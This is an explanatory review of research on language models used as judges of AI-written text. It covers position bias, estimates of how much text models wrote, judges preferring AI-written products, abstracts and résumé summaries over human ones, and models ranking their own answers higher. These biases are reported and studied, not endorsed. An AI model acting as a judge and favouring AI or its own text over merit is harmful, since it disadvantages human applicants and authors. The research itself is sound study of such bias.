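# AI-written work judged by AI: biases in the judges and the selection pressures they create

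## What is a closed loop of AI writing and AI judging?

In a closed loop of AI writing and AI judging, language models write text, language models score it, and the scores shape what people and models write next. A language model (LLM) is a system that has learned from large amounts of text to predict which words come next; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. The same model can draft a document or grade one. People now use language models to write and judge research papers, grant proposals and job applications, and developers use them to write and judge the text that trains later models.

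Research funding is a simple example. A researcher gives a language model the funder's criteria, a title and an aim, and the model writes a proposal. The funder receives more applications than its reviewers can read, so a second language model scores them all and only the highest-scoring ones reach a panel. The following year, applicants study the winning proposals or paste them into their own model as examples, so the new proposals resemble the old winners a little more than they otherwise would.

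In Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape*, the statistician Adrian Barnett describes using PRISM, a free writing tool from OpenAI, to draft an Australian medical research grant application. Barnett gave PRISM the criteria, a guide to good applications, and the title and aim of a bid that had failed. After two hours and about twenty more prompts, Barnett had a nearly complete application that, in Barnett's opinion, flowed more clearly than the human original. This was a single draft, and no panel scored it. Barnett predicts that easier drafting will bring more applications and lower success rates, that desperate researchers will then apply more often, and that reviewers will run short and those who remain will turn to AI.

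### The four steps

1. Generate: a language model writes a text, or rewrites a person's draft.
2. Judge: a language model scores the text or compares it with others.
3. Select: somebody acts on the verdicts, by accepting a paper, funding a project, inviting a candidate to interview or keeping an answer as training data.
4. Imitate or retrain: authors copy what won, or a developer updates a model on the verdicts.

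Through imitation or retraining, any trait that helps a text win becomes more common in later rounds. "Selection pressure" here means the advantage such a trait has. Without imitation or retraining, there is only a series of separate decisions.

The loop is closed when AI does both the writing and the judging, and the verdicts influence what is written next. It is half-closed when AI does one of the two jobs and people do the other. It is open when the verdicts don't affect later writing, as in a laboratory test where a model picks between two abstracts and nobody rewrites anything afterwards.

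In practice, a loop can be partly closed. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave each paper one AI review alongside at least two human ones. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) cites a survey in which more than half of researchers reported using AI tools while reviewing. So a conference may be running a partly closed loop even if it never approved AI judging.

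Loops also differ in whether they run through people or through training, which affects how selection works. With papers, grants and job applications, authors have to notice what wins, and they get a few rounds a year at most. In training, a developer has an AI judge compare a model's answers and then updates the model towards the preferred ones (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, is the best-known version). The update raises the probability of whatever the judge preferred, flaws included, without anyone having to notice what that was. The two kinds of loop can also connect, since published papers and reviews can end up in later models' training data.

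### How an AI judge works

An AI judge is an ordinary language model with a grading instruction placed before the text. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reproduces a typical instruction. The model is to act as an expert evaluator, consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and reply with only a whole number from 0 to 100. Under a companion instruction, the model picks the better of two answers to the same question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes another format in which the judge also receives a reference answer, which helps on factual questions the judge might get wrong. Grant proposals have no reference answer, so in practice a funder or a conference has to choose between scoring and comparing.

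Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, compared scoring papers individually with choosing between pairs, using 232 submissions to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The main judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, which read only titles and abstracts for the results given here. When it scored papers one at a time on a scale of 1 to 10, it gave 97% of them scores between 6 and 8. The acceptance threshold was 6, so it flagged only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below that threshold. When it chose between pairs, and an Elo formula (the rating system from chess) turned wins and losses into scores, it flagged 66.4% of those same papers.

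Comparing did better mostly because of where the cut-offs were set. The two methods ranked the papers about equally well, with rank correlations to human scores of 0.42 and 0.41. Huang and Zhou then reran both methods on all 11,513 scored submissions and moved each cut-off so that it rejected the right share of papers, and one-at-a-time scoring came out slightly ahead. Its scores had partly separated better papers from worse ones, but they were bunched above the original cut-off. Neither method ranked the papers well. On the full set, the one-at-a-time scores correlated with human scores at 0.20, while a single human reviewer's scores correlated with the average of the other reviewers' at 0.45.

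Larger models can be lenient too. In a study led by Verma, six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 conference with an acceptance rate below 25%. Four of the models accepted nearly everything, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds.

But leniency matters less in a loop than these figures suggest, because selection pressure arises only when a judge prefers some texts to others. A judge that adds two points to every paper doesn't change the ranking, so if a funder takes the top hundred, the extra points give authors no reason to write differently.

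### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to pick a text because it came first or second in the prompt. Researchers test for it by running every pair twice, once in each order. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) did this with 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that human experts had compared, and measured how far one position's share of wins was from one half. The difference was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, or a 69–31 split between positions. A related measure is how often a judge's preferred text changes when the order is swapped. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which had eight AI judges compare chatbot answers containing advertising, the preference changed 31.4% of the time on average and 24.4% for the most consistent judge.

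Asking the same judge again does not expose its bias, because a judge that always picked the first text would be perfectly consistent. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both gave almost identical verdicts on repeated runs, and both had strong position bias.

A model's position bias can also vary between tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored a modest 0.041 for position bias on MT-Bench. But when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the same position for 795 pairs regardless of which text was there, and in 794 of them it chose the second. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that the bias is strongest when the candidates are close in quality, which may partly explain the difference.

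Position bias on its own puts little selection pressure on writing, because the order in which texts are shown is not a trait that authors can copy. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results also cancels much of the bias. But an experimenter who always put the AI-written text second, with a judge like Haiku 4.5 that favors the second text, would mistake position bias for a preference for AI-written text.

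### When a preference is a bias

Suppose a judge picks the AI-written abstract over the human one in 70 pairs out of 100. If the AI-written abstract was better in those 70, the judge was right. The preference is a bias only if it departs from a reference verdict, which is an independent decision on which text is better. That verdict has to come from an answer key, human raters or models not involved in the comparison.

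The same AI judge can look mediocre or excellent depending on the standard it is compared with. Norman and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.49 against the human votes in MT-Bench and 0.88 on JudgeBench, a set of problems with objectively correct answers. Papers and proposals have no answer key, and human judgments of them are unreliable. On a scale where 1 would mean that reviewers always agree, Huang and Zhou put the reliability of a single ICLR reviewer's score at 0.33 and that of the average of about four reviewers at 0.66. An AI judge that disagrees with one human reviewer is therefore not necessarily wrong.

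### Estimating how much text a model wrote

Another problem with studying real papers and proposals is that nobody knows for certain which ones AI wrote. Many studies rely on α, an estimate of the fraction of text that a language model wrote or substantially rewrote. Liang, Izzo and colleagues developed this estimate for peer reviews in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024).

The method starts with human reviews from before ChatGPT and a language model's reviews of the same papers, and measures how often each adjective appears in the sentences of each set. It treats any new collection of reviews as a mixture, (1 − α)P + αQ, where P is the human word pattern, Q is the AI pattern and α is the AI share. It then picks the α that makes the observed sentences most probable. To use invented numbers, if "meticulous" appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 31 of every 1,000 AI sentences,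 a new collection with 4 per 1,000 would have an α of 0.1. The full calculation uses all the adjectives at once. On test mixtures of known composition, the estimate was within 2.4 percentage points of the truth. For ICLR reviews, it rose from 1.6% before ChatGPT to 10.6% in the 2024 round.

α cannot separate AI editing from AI authorship. It barely moved when Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT fix only typos and grammar. But when they had ChatGPT expand a reviewer's bullet points into full prose, the result was counted as AI text, even though every judgement in it came from a person. A high α can therefore mean either that AI put human ideas into words or that the text contains no human ideas.

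Word lists also go out of date. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026), in *Beyond Via*, found that newer models have stopped using "delve" and "intricate", which were once typical of ChatGPT, so lists based on older models will probably undercount newer AI text. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), a study of peer review, took its word frequencies from computer-science abstracts that predate November 2023 and applied them to reviews as well as papers.

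Some people naturally write in the style this method attributes to AI. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, ran the method on journal abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and got an average α of 0.044. It reached 0.17 in economics and management and in the arts and humanities, and 0.09 in the United States, compared with roughly 0 to 0.01 in Russia. Using separate word lists for each country and field removed most of these differences. A rise in α within one field over time is therefore decent evidence of AI writing, but comparisons between fields or countries need to be corrected for their different baselines first.

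### Why AI judging spread

The usual explanation is that submissions grew faster than the number of people available to read them. Monthly submissions to arXiv, the preprint server where much of physics, mathematics and computer science first appears, roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). On October 1, 2026, as a stopgap, arXiv limited every author to two papers a month and at most three active submissions at a time. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's advisory council, blaming a small share of authors for sending large numbers of low-quality papers and using up volunteer moderators' time.

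arXiv responded by restricting authors. Conferences, which owe each paper several full reviews, have felt more pull towards automation. ICLR 2026 had 19,525 valid submissions and needed 76,139 reviews. AAAI received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about double the year before, and only then began its trial of AI reviews. The headcount complicates the story, since AAAI also tripled its programme committee, to 28,000 people, so reviewers there grew faster than papers. Presumably the scarce thing was experienced attention, which a conference cannot triple in a year.

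### What makes a loop harmful

The damage from a closed loop compounds when the judge rewards something other than merit and authors, or a training process, adapt to what it rewards. If the judge rewards merit and authors adapt, the loop does what peer review is meant to do, only faster. If the judge is biased but nobody adapts, some good proposals lose unfairly every year, but the pool of submissions stays the same.

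In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that a world of AI authors and AI reviewers is survivable if the loop has a reward function, meaning a measure of what counts as better, and wants human reviewers to supply one. But a closed loop already has a reward function, which is whatever its judge scores highly, whether or not anyone chose it.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this worry mathematically. Authors choose between work aimed at acceptance and riskier exploratory work, while reviewers choose between careful checking and relying on quick signals of merit. Quick reviewing makes acceptance-oriented work more rewarding, and a large volume of that work makes quick reviewing more tempting. If both effects are strong enough, the community can settle into either of two stable states, one with exploration and careful review and one with neither.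 Which one it reaches depends on where it starts and on whether authors or reviewers adapt faster. In the state with neither, no author or reviewer gains by changing alone. The numerical runs use illustrative inputs, so the model shows that a community could get stuck in this state, but not whether any real conference has.

Evidence from actual publishing is stronger for parts of the loop than for the whole. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 230 publications and institutional records. They found solid evidence that AI has scaled up both writing and reviewing, and that authors can shift AI verdicts without improving the science. They found much less evidence on how authors adapt after a venue changes its rules, or on whether current papers and reviews affect later models. They call a loop closed only if there is a traceable path from a particular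 output to its successor. By that standard, it is far easier to find out what a judge rewards than to show that the pool of writing has changed in response.

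## Do AI judges prefer AI-written text to human-written text?

Language models usually choose AI-written text over human-written text about the same thing. It is hard to tell how much of this is bias, because the AI-written text might be better. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tried to separate bias from quality by giving people the same choices they gave the models.

Laurito and colleagues took their design from research on hiring discrimination, where experimenters send employers matching job applications under, for instance, Swedish-sounding and Arab-sounding names. In their study, the judge compared two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a language model, without being told which was which.

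### Products, papers and films

The study used 109 products from an e-commerce site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The human descriptions were the sellers' listings, the papers' abstracts and plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five models also described the items: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Llama 3.1 70B from Meta, Mixtral 8x22B from Mistral and Qwen2.5 72B from Alibaba.

The models worked from different material in each domain. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the seller's text to a list of features, and each model wrote from that list and the product's title. For papers, the models read everything except the abstract. They also had instructions to match the human abstract's length, because otherwise they wrote two to three times as much. For films, they received only the title and year, so they had to write from memory.

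The same five models then acted as judges and saw every pair in both orders. They chose which of two products to recommend, which of two papers to include in a literature review, or which of two films to recommend buying. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) later rebuilt the results from the study's records and found that the runs included only 93 of the 100 papers. Averaged over all 25 combinations of writer and judge, the models chose the AI-written text 78% of the time for products, 63% for films and 61% for abstracts.

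Those averages hide large differences between the models that wrote the text. Within each domain, the judges' favorite model beat their least favorite by 18 to 26 percentage points. The five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time.

### Why the comparison with people matters

Even a 95% preference for AI text is evidence of bias only when compared with a reference, and Laurito and colleagues used human choices as theirs. They hired 13 research assistants, six per domain, to choose between descriptions written by humans and by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 without knowing which was which. They treated the rate at which the assistants chose AI text as a plausible upper limit on how much better that text really was, and counted only the models' preference beyond that rate as bias.

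| What the text described | Writer | People chose the AI text | Models chose the AI text | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

People preferred the sellers' product listings by a wide margin, but the models preferred GPT-4's versions by an even wider one. People also leaned towards GPT-4's abstracts, so part of the models' preference for those may have been good judgment. The models didn't favour GPT-3.5's film summaries any more than people did.

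The weak point is the human comparison, which used only six people per domain, all paid assistants rather than shoppers or scientists choosing for themselves. The models could also in principle have responded to real signs of quality that the assistants missed, though it's hard to see what those would be in two descriptions of the same product.

The results also depend on how the researchers counted undecided answers. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reported that people chose GPT-4's abstracts 60% of the time. They chose GPT-4's abstract 167 times and the human author's 88 times, and answered "no preference" 24 times. Without the undecided answers, GPT-4's share is 65%. The models' own failures to choose did not lower the share for AI text in the same way. If the 2025 percentages were calculated like this, the gap for GPT-4's abstracts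 is perhaps five points smaller than it looks. The gap for products would clearly remain, since people in the earlier version picked the human listing over GPT-4's by 138 to 59.

In 2024 the team called the result for abstracts inconclusive, because models might be good at writing abstracts. In 2025 they counted all three domains as evidence of bias. Their earlier caution about abstracts still seems right.

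Position bias may have had the opposite effect and hidden some of the preference. Suppose a judge picks whichever text comes first 80% of the time, and picks the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases. Over both orders, it will seem to prefer AI text only 58% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9). Among the 27 runs in the study whose records allow a check, Żatuchin found that order rather than content decided 40% of items in the median run. So the human rates may be a little too low and the model rates too close to one half, and nobody has corrected for both at once.

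### Is it AI authorship that the judges like?

In a letter to the journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) praised the study but objected to how it discussed identity. Employers in the hiring experiments saw a name, but the models in this study saw only unlabeled prose, so their preference may have little to do with recognizing an AI author.

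In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) first defended the human texts. These were real listings, abstracts and plot summaries. Experts had typically written the listings and abstracts, since online sellers often hire professionals and researchers work hard on their abstracts. That answers the suspicion that the models beat careless amateurs. The defence is less convincing for the film plot summaries, which Wikipedia's editors write to inform readers, not to sell anything. Skilled human authors can also lose fairly to a better writer, so the original design needed human judges as well as good human texts.

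The two sides disagree less about the role of identity than they seem to. Laurito and colleagues had already said they were testing the stylistic traces of authorship, and they did not assume that the models recognized who or what had written a text. They also left open whether the judges were penalizing something in the human texts, such as signs that the author belonged to a marginalized group, rather than favoring something in the AI texts.

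Some evidence from newer models fits Yu's reading. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to the ICLR 2027 conference and changed only the section in which authors state how they used AI. Six AI reviewers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, rated the versions. All six gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work than when it said that the authors had used no AI. A statement that AI had only polished the writing made no significant difference.

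For these models, openly declaring AI authorship counts against a paper. If older judges had the same bias, they must have chosen AI-written text for its prose, not because an AI wrote it. That would strengthen the selection pressure, because an author can copy a style, or have a model supply it, without declaring anything.

Leysen and colleagues did not vary the prose, so their results cannot show whether judges from late 2026 still prefer AI-written text. The percentages in the Laurito study describe five models from 2023 and 2024, so anyone planning to use a current model as a judge would need to run the comparison again.

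### Résumés

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, looked for the same preference in job applications. They took 2,245 résumés that people had posted on a résumé-building site before language models were widely used, removed the opening summary from each, and had a model write a new one from the rest of the résumé. The judge then saw only the original and new summaries, in random order, and picked the stronger. Both described the same candidate, so a fair judge could base its choice only on the writing.

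Xu and colleagues report bias as how often the judge picked the AI summary minus how often it picked the human one. A bias of 82% means the judge picked the AI summary 91 times out of 100 and the human one 9 times. Eight of the nine judges favored the AI summaries, with biases from 26% to 98%.

The next step was to allow for quality. Xu and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from whether the judge had written the summary, along with measurable features of the text: its length, tone, use of pronouns and verbs, and similarity to the rest of the résumé. If β is the estimated effect of the judge having written the summary, the adjusted bias is

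e^β / (1 + e^β) − 1 / (1 + e^β),

or the difference in selection rates between two summaries that match on all those features. It came to between 67% and 82% for the larger models, among them GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. In choices out of 100, that is roughly 84 to 91 for the AI summary.

These effects are huge, but the adjustment probably doesn't remove all the differences in quality. Some of the human summaries were easy to beat. A quarter of them had 32 words or fewer, and the shortest had three, while the models were told to write between 32 and 84 words. The statistical model accounts for length, but word and pronoun counts don't measure whether a summary makes a good case for the candidate.

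Xu and colleagues had nine annotators compare human summaries with AI ones, at 30 pairs each. The three judges tested this way (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B) consistently picked their own summaries, even in pairs where the annotators thought the human one was better. This is the most direct evidence of bias in the study, but it rests on only three annotators per judge.

Many applicants write their own summary and ask a model to improve it, so Xu and colleagues also tested such summaries. The preference was weaker overall but persisted, and for some judges the difference in selection rates still exceeded 90%.

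Each judge compared human summaries only with its own, so the results combine a general preference for AI-written text with any extra preference the judge has for its own writing. When the judges compared their own summaries with another model's, their preference for their own was weaker and varied from model to model. This suggests that a general preference for AI-written text accounts for much of the effect.

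To see how this could affect a shortlist, Xu and colleagues simulated screening in 24 occupations. In each run they entered five candidates twice each, once with the human summary and once with the judge's own version, and the judge picked four of the ten résumés for interview. The AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely than the human versions to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was greatest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and car repair.

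Real employers don't see every candidate twice, or a pool in which exactly half the applicants have used the employer's own model. If nearly everyone in the pool used AI, fewer people would benefit from the advantage over human-written résumés, because there would be few human-written résumés left to outrank. The remaining human writers would still face the full penalty. So each applicant has a reason to use AI whether or not it makes the résumé more informative.

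### Web pages in AI search

AI search engines also choose between texts, though users see only the result. The engine retrieves several pages, and a language model writes an answer that draws on some more than others. In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built such engines on small models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and gave them five pages for each question. They measured a page's visibility by how much of the answer cited it and how early the citations appeared.

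They then had language models compare the pages that differed most in visibility, explain the difference, and condense thousands of explanations into a set of rules, such as covering the topic comprehensively. They tagged the rules with keywords and measured the overlap between two sets as the number of keywords found in both divided by the number found in either. The overlap was 79% between the Google and OpenAI engines and 84% for each of the other two pairings. The rules differed much more by kind of question than by vendor, and those for shopping questions overlapped by only 35% to 40% with those for general ones.

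Some of the agreement between vendors may come from the method, since language models wrote the explanations as well as the answers. But when Wu and colleagues tested the rules, those learned from the Google engine still raised a page's visibility in the other two engines, though less than rules learned from those engines did. A publisher who writes for one AI search engine can therefore expect to gain visibility in its competitors too.

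This test showed how much visibility a page can gain from AI rewriting. With five pages competing, an average page has about 20% of the visibility. On research questions in the Google engine, a page that a language model had rewritten to be more fluent reached 28%, and one rewritten to follow the learned rules reached 44%. No person rewrote the same pages for comparison, so the gain could come from clearer, fuller text as easily as from a preference for AI prose.

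### Where the preference is small or absent

Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, found that human reviewers' decisions on edited abstracts did not depend on whether a person or GPT-4o had written the starting text. In the study, 297 participants with a computer science background edited either the original abstract of a published paper or one written by GPT-4o, and received a bonus if their version was accepted. Three reviewers then compared each edited abstract with the original, without knowing where the edited version had come from.

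The result is about AI drafts that humans had edited, and the payment scheme may have hidden small differences because reviewers earned extra for scoring close to their peers. Still, it fits the Laurito figures, in which people chose AI-written abstracts about half the time or slightly more. It also strengthens the case for comparing AI judges with people, because if people are roughly indifferent between two kinds of abstract, an AI judge's strong preference needs some other explanation. People may have stronger preferences between whole papers. *LLM-REVal* (2025), a simulation of peer review, had human annotators compare 15 pairs of papers in which AI reviewers had scored the AI-written paper much higher. The annotators favored the human-written paper in 57% of cases and the AI-written one in 33%.

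The clearest null results among AI judges come from very small models. In the 2024 version of the Laurito study, Qwen1.5 4B chose AI-written text between 50% and 56% of the time, while larger judges often chose GPT-4's descriptions more than 80% of the time. Llama 3.2 1B was the only judge in the hiring study that did not favor its own summaries. Small models may lack the preference for AI-written text, or they may be so bad at telling texts apart that they choose almost at random, which would also make them look unbiased.

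The preference is therefore largest where a capable model judges short promotional text, such as product listings and résumé summaries. For abstracts and GPT-4's film summaries, AI judges favor the AI text by 11 to 17 points more than humans do, a gap small enough that a better human sample could change the conclusion. For GPT-3.5's film summaries, there is no such gap.

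## Does a model favour its own text in particular?

An AI judge that favours AI-written text in general may favour its own text even more. The hiring study mostly measured these two biases together. If each model favours only its own writing, a funder could cancel the advantage by choosing a judge that few applicants write with. Changing the judge would make little difference if models share preferences, because much the same texts would win under any judge.

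Much of the strong self-preference that early studies seemed to find turned out to have other causes. The remaining effect is smaller and varies from judge to judge, although a study of eight recent models found it in every one.

### The first claim

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had models summarise news articles and then asked each model to choose between its own summary and one from another source. They also tested whether the models could recognise their own summaries, and found that the better a model was at this, the more it preferred its own. This suggested that a judge may favour its own work because it recognises it. Some researchers also saw a safety problem, because a model that recognises its own output has information about itself that it was not given.

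The claim that models recognise their own text has not held up well. Żatuchin cites two later studies that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. The problem with the claim that models prefer their own text was that nobody had checked whether the judges were right.

### When the judge's own answer really is better

If a model answers every question better than a weaker one and picks its own answer every time, it is judging well, so later studies added a reference verdict on which answer was better.

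Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers, namely maths problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs checked by tests. They counted a judge's vote for itself as harmful only when its own answer was wrong. When strong judges preferred their own answers, those answers were usually right.

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead used the votes of three models that had written none of the answers (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). A judge's bias score was the share of wins it gave itself minus the share those three models gave it. Qwen2.5 72B, for instance, preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of cases. The three outside models preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5% of cases, so if anything Qwen slightly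 underrated its own answers. Comparing Qwen's verdicts only with Llama's would have made Qwen look biased, because Llama preferred Qwen's answers in only 50.0% of cases.

The three models are a decent but far from perfect substitute for human judges, agreeing with the human verdict on 74 of the 100 pairs that people also compared. Because the reference comes from language models, the subtraction also removes any preference that all models share, so the score can detect only preferences particular to one model.

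To test whether the preference depended on style, Chen, Wang and colleagues then had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in a single style, either "attractive" or humorous, while keeping the content. The bias of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and that of Qwen2.5 7B from 8.4 to 5.9. Across the four examples they discuss, the bias fell by 30% to 61%. A good part of the preference was therefore for wording, but some of it remained after the rewrite.

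Small judges seemed much more biased than large ones. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters had a bias score of 41.7 points, while the one with 14 billion scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues recommended using larger models as judges.

But random choice is a simpler explanation for the 41.7. A model that small writes much worse answers than Llama 3.1 70B, so a fair judge would rarely pick them. If the small model cannot tell good answers from bad ones and chooses at random, it will pick its own about half the time and look very biased without preferring its own text.

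### When the judge is guessing

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation. A judge tends to give wrong answers to questions it finds hard, and it is also likely to judge answers to those questions poorly. So a vote for its own wrong answer may reflect the difficulty of the question rather than a preference for its own text.

They start with unearned self-preference, the average probability that a judge votes for its own answer when that answer lost according to the reference verdict. For each question, they then replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that also lost to the same opponent, and ask the judge again. This keeps the question just as hard while leaving the judge no answer of its own to prefer.

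The effect of authorship is the difference between the two votes:

surplus = average of [ s(x, own, opponent) − s(x, other, opponent) ]

Here s(x, A, B) is the probability that the judge picks A over B on question x, "own" is the judge's losing answer, and "other" is the losing answer from a different model.

AlpacaEval is a set of everyday requests to chatbots. When Qwen2.5 14B's answer to one of these requests had lost to Llama 3.1 70B's, Qwen still gave its own answer a 24.9% chance of being better, on average. It gave other models' losing answers 15.7%. Its own answers therefore got an extra 9.2 points, and the other 15.7 points came from poor judging unrelated to authorship.

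Repeating the calculation for the whole Qwen2.5 family, always against Llama 3.1 70B, changes which judges seem worrying. All figures are percentages except the surplus, which is in percentage points.

| Judge's size (parameters) | Vote for own losing answers | Vote for others' losing answers | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7 | 49.1 | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4 | 43.7 | −2.3 |
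| 7 billion | 35.8 | 32.5 | 3.3 |
| 14 billion | 24.9 | 15.7 | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3 | 10.4 | 11.9 |

The smallest model did no better than chance, voting for losing answers half the time whether they were its own or not. Larger models voted for their own losing answers less often, but the gap between that rate and their rate for others' losing answers was wider. They made fewer mistakes as judges, but authorship explained more of the mistakes they did make.

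Roytburg and colleagues ran this test on the designs of four earlier studies, and about half of the results remained statistically significant. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, leaving 10.4%. Readers could mistake their abstract to mean that the surviving cases hold 89.6% of the effect.

I would not read that as nine tenths of all self-preference being an illusion.

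The average reduction counts every judge equally, and judges whose self-preference fell by more than 100%, leaving a negative surplus, pull it up. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model still had more than half of its measured bias after the correction. The correction removes the least bias from capable models, which people usually choose as judges.

The correction weakened the original news-summary experiment most. When Roytburg and colleagues reran it with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, the surplus was negative in all four tests, at −18 to −23 points. Both models voted for other models' losing summaries more often than for their own. This probably doesn't show a bias against their own summaries. The replacement summaries for GPT-4 came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and may have been better than GPT-4's even where both lost. The tests were also small, with 59 to 173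 cases each. Still, the experiment that started the field no longer offers much support for self-preference.

Swapping one wrong answer for another can also change the conclusion, so a judge might favour its own answer because it agrees with the conclusion. To rule this out, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test on the checkable tasks, using only replacements that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Three of the eleven judges still had a clear surplus: Llama 3.3 70B (13.5 points), Qwen2.5 32B (11.8) and Qwen2.5 72B (7.9). The other eight were at or below zero. Because the conclusions matched, the surplus for the first three came from the reasoning or wording.

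### Five models judging one another

Żatuchin looked for self-preference without any reference verdicts, using the data from the Laurito study. Its five models had served as both writers and judges, so the results for each domain form a five-by-five grid. Each cell holds the share of choices in which judge j picked writer i's text over the human text. Żatuchin modelled that share as a sum:

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j] + e_ij

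Here μ is the overall average, a_i is how highly the judges as a group rate writer i, b_j is how highly judge j rates AI text by any writer, and e_ij is noise. The own-model premium, γ, applies only when writer and judge are the same model. In a complete grid, it equals the average of the five cells where a model judged its own text minus the average of the other twenty.

For products, the models chose their own descriptions 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions 77.5% of the time, a difference of 1.3 points. The difference was −1.0 points for abstracts and 5.4 for films. Pooled, it was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin then relabelled which judge counted as each writer's "own" in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of those labellings gave a difference at least as large. The judge that chose a writer's text most often was the writer itself in only 4 of 15 cases.

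In Żatuchin's simulations, the pooled test had a 97% chance of detecting an own-model premium of 5 points and an 80% chance of detecting one of 3.4 points. The null result is therefore good evidence against a large premium in these five models, but almost no evidence for or against a 2-point premium. The question is least settled for films, where the test had only a 42% chance of detecting a 5-point premium.

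Żatuchin declares a commercial interest. Żatuchin's company, Rankfor.AI, sells measurements of how AI engines describe brands, and it matters to that business whether those engines have the same preferences. But the counts are public, so anyone can redo the calculation. The age of the five models is a bigger limitation.

### Newer judges and their own answers

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from recent models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from four developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer 620 questions that practising doctors had submitted to a medical AI service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, in random order and without names. For every answer, the measure of bias was

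average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it.

On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher (closer to first) than the other judges did, with a 95% interval from 1.18 to 1.26. All eight models did this, including those whose answers were among the weakest. The comparison is between rankings of the same answer, so the answer's quality cancels out.

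A small part of that gap arises because the other judges promote their own answers, which pushes this model's answer down in their rankings. If every judge promotes its own answer equally, each moves it up by about 1.07 places, which is still a lot in a list of eight. The gap was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, when the models judged consultations with simulated patients.

Again, self-preference doesn't seem to come from judges identifying answers as their own. When Ansari and colleagues told the judges which model had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places.

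This result and Żatuchin's can both be right, because the tests used different models and different tasks. In the product and abstract tests, every writer described the same item from the same facts. In the medical test, each model decided what to recommend. A model that judges one drug to be the right treatment will recommend it, and will then rank highly any answer that agrees. Żatuchin makes this point about an older experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models chose between retrieved passages and passages that a model had written to answer a question. The own-model premium there was 14.8 points, but the experiment couldn't separate a preference for the model's own text from a preference for the answer it would have given anyway.

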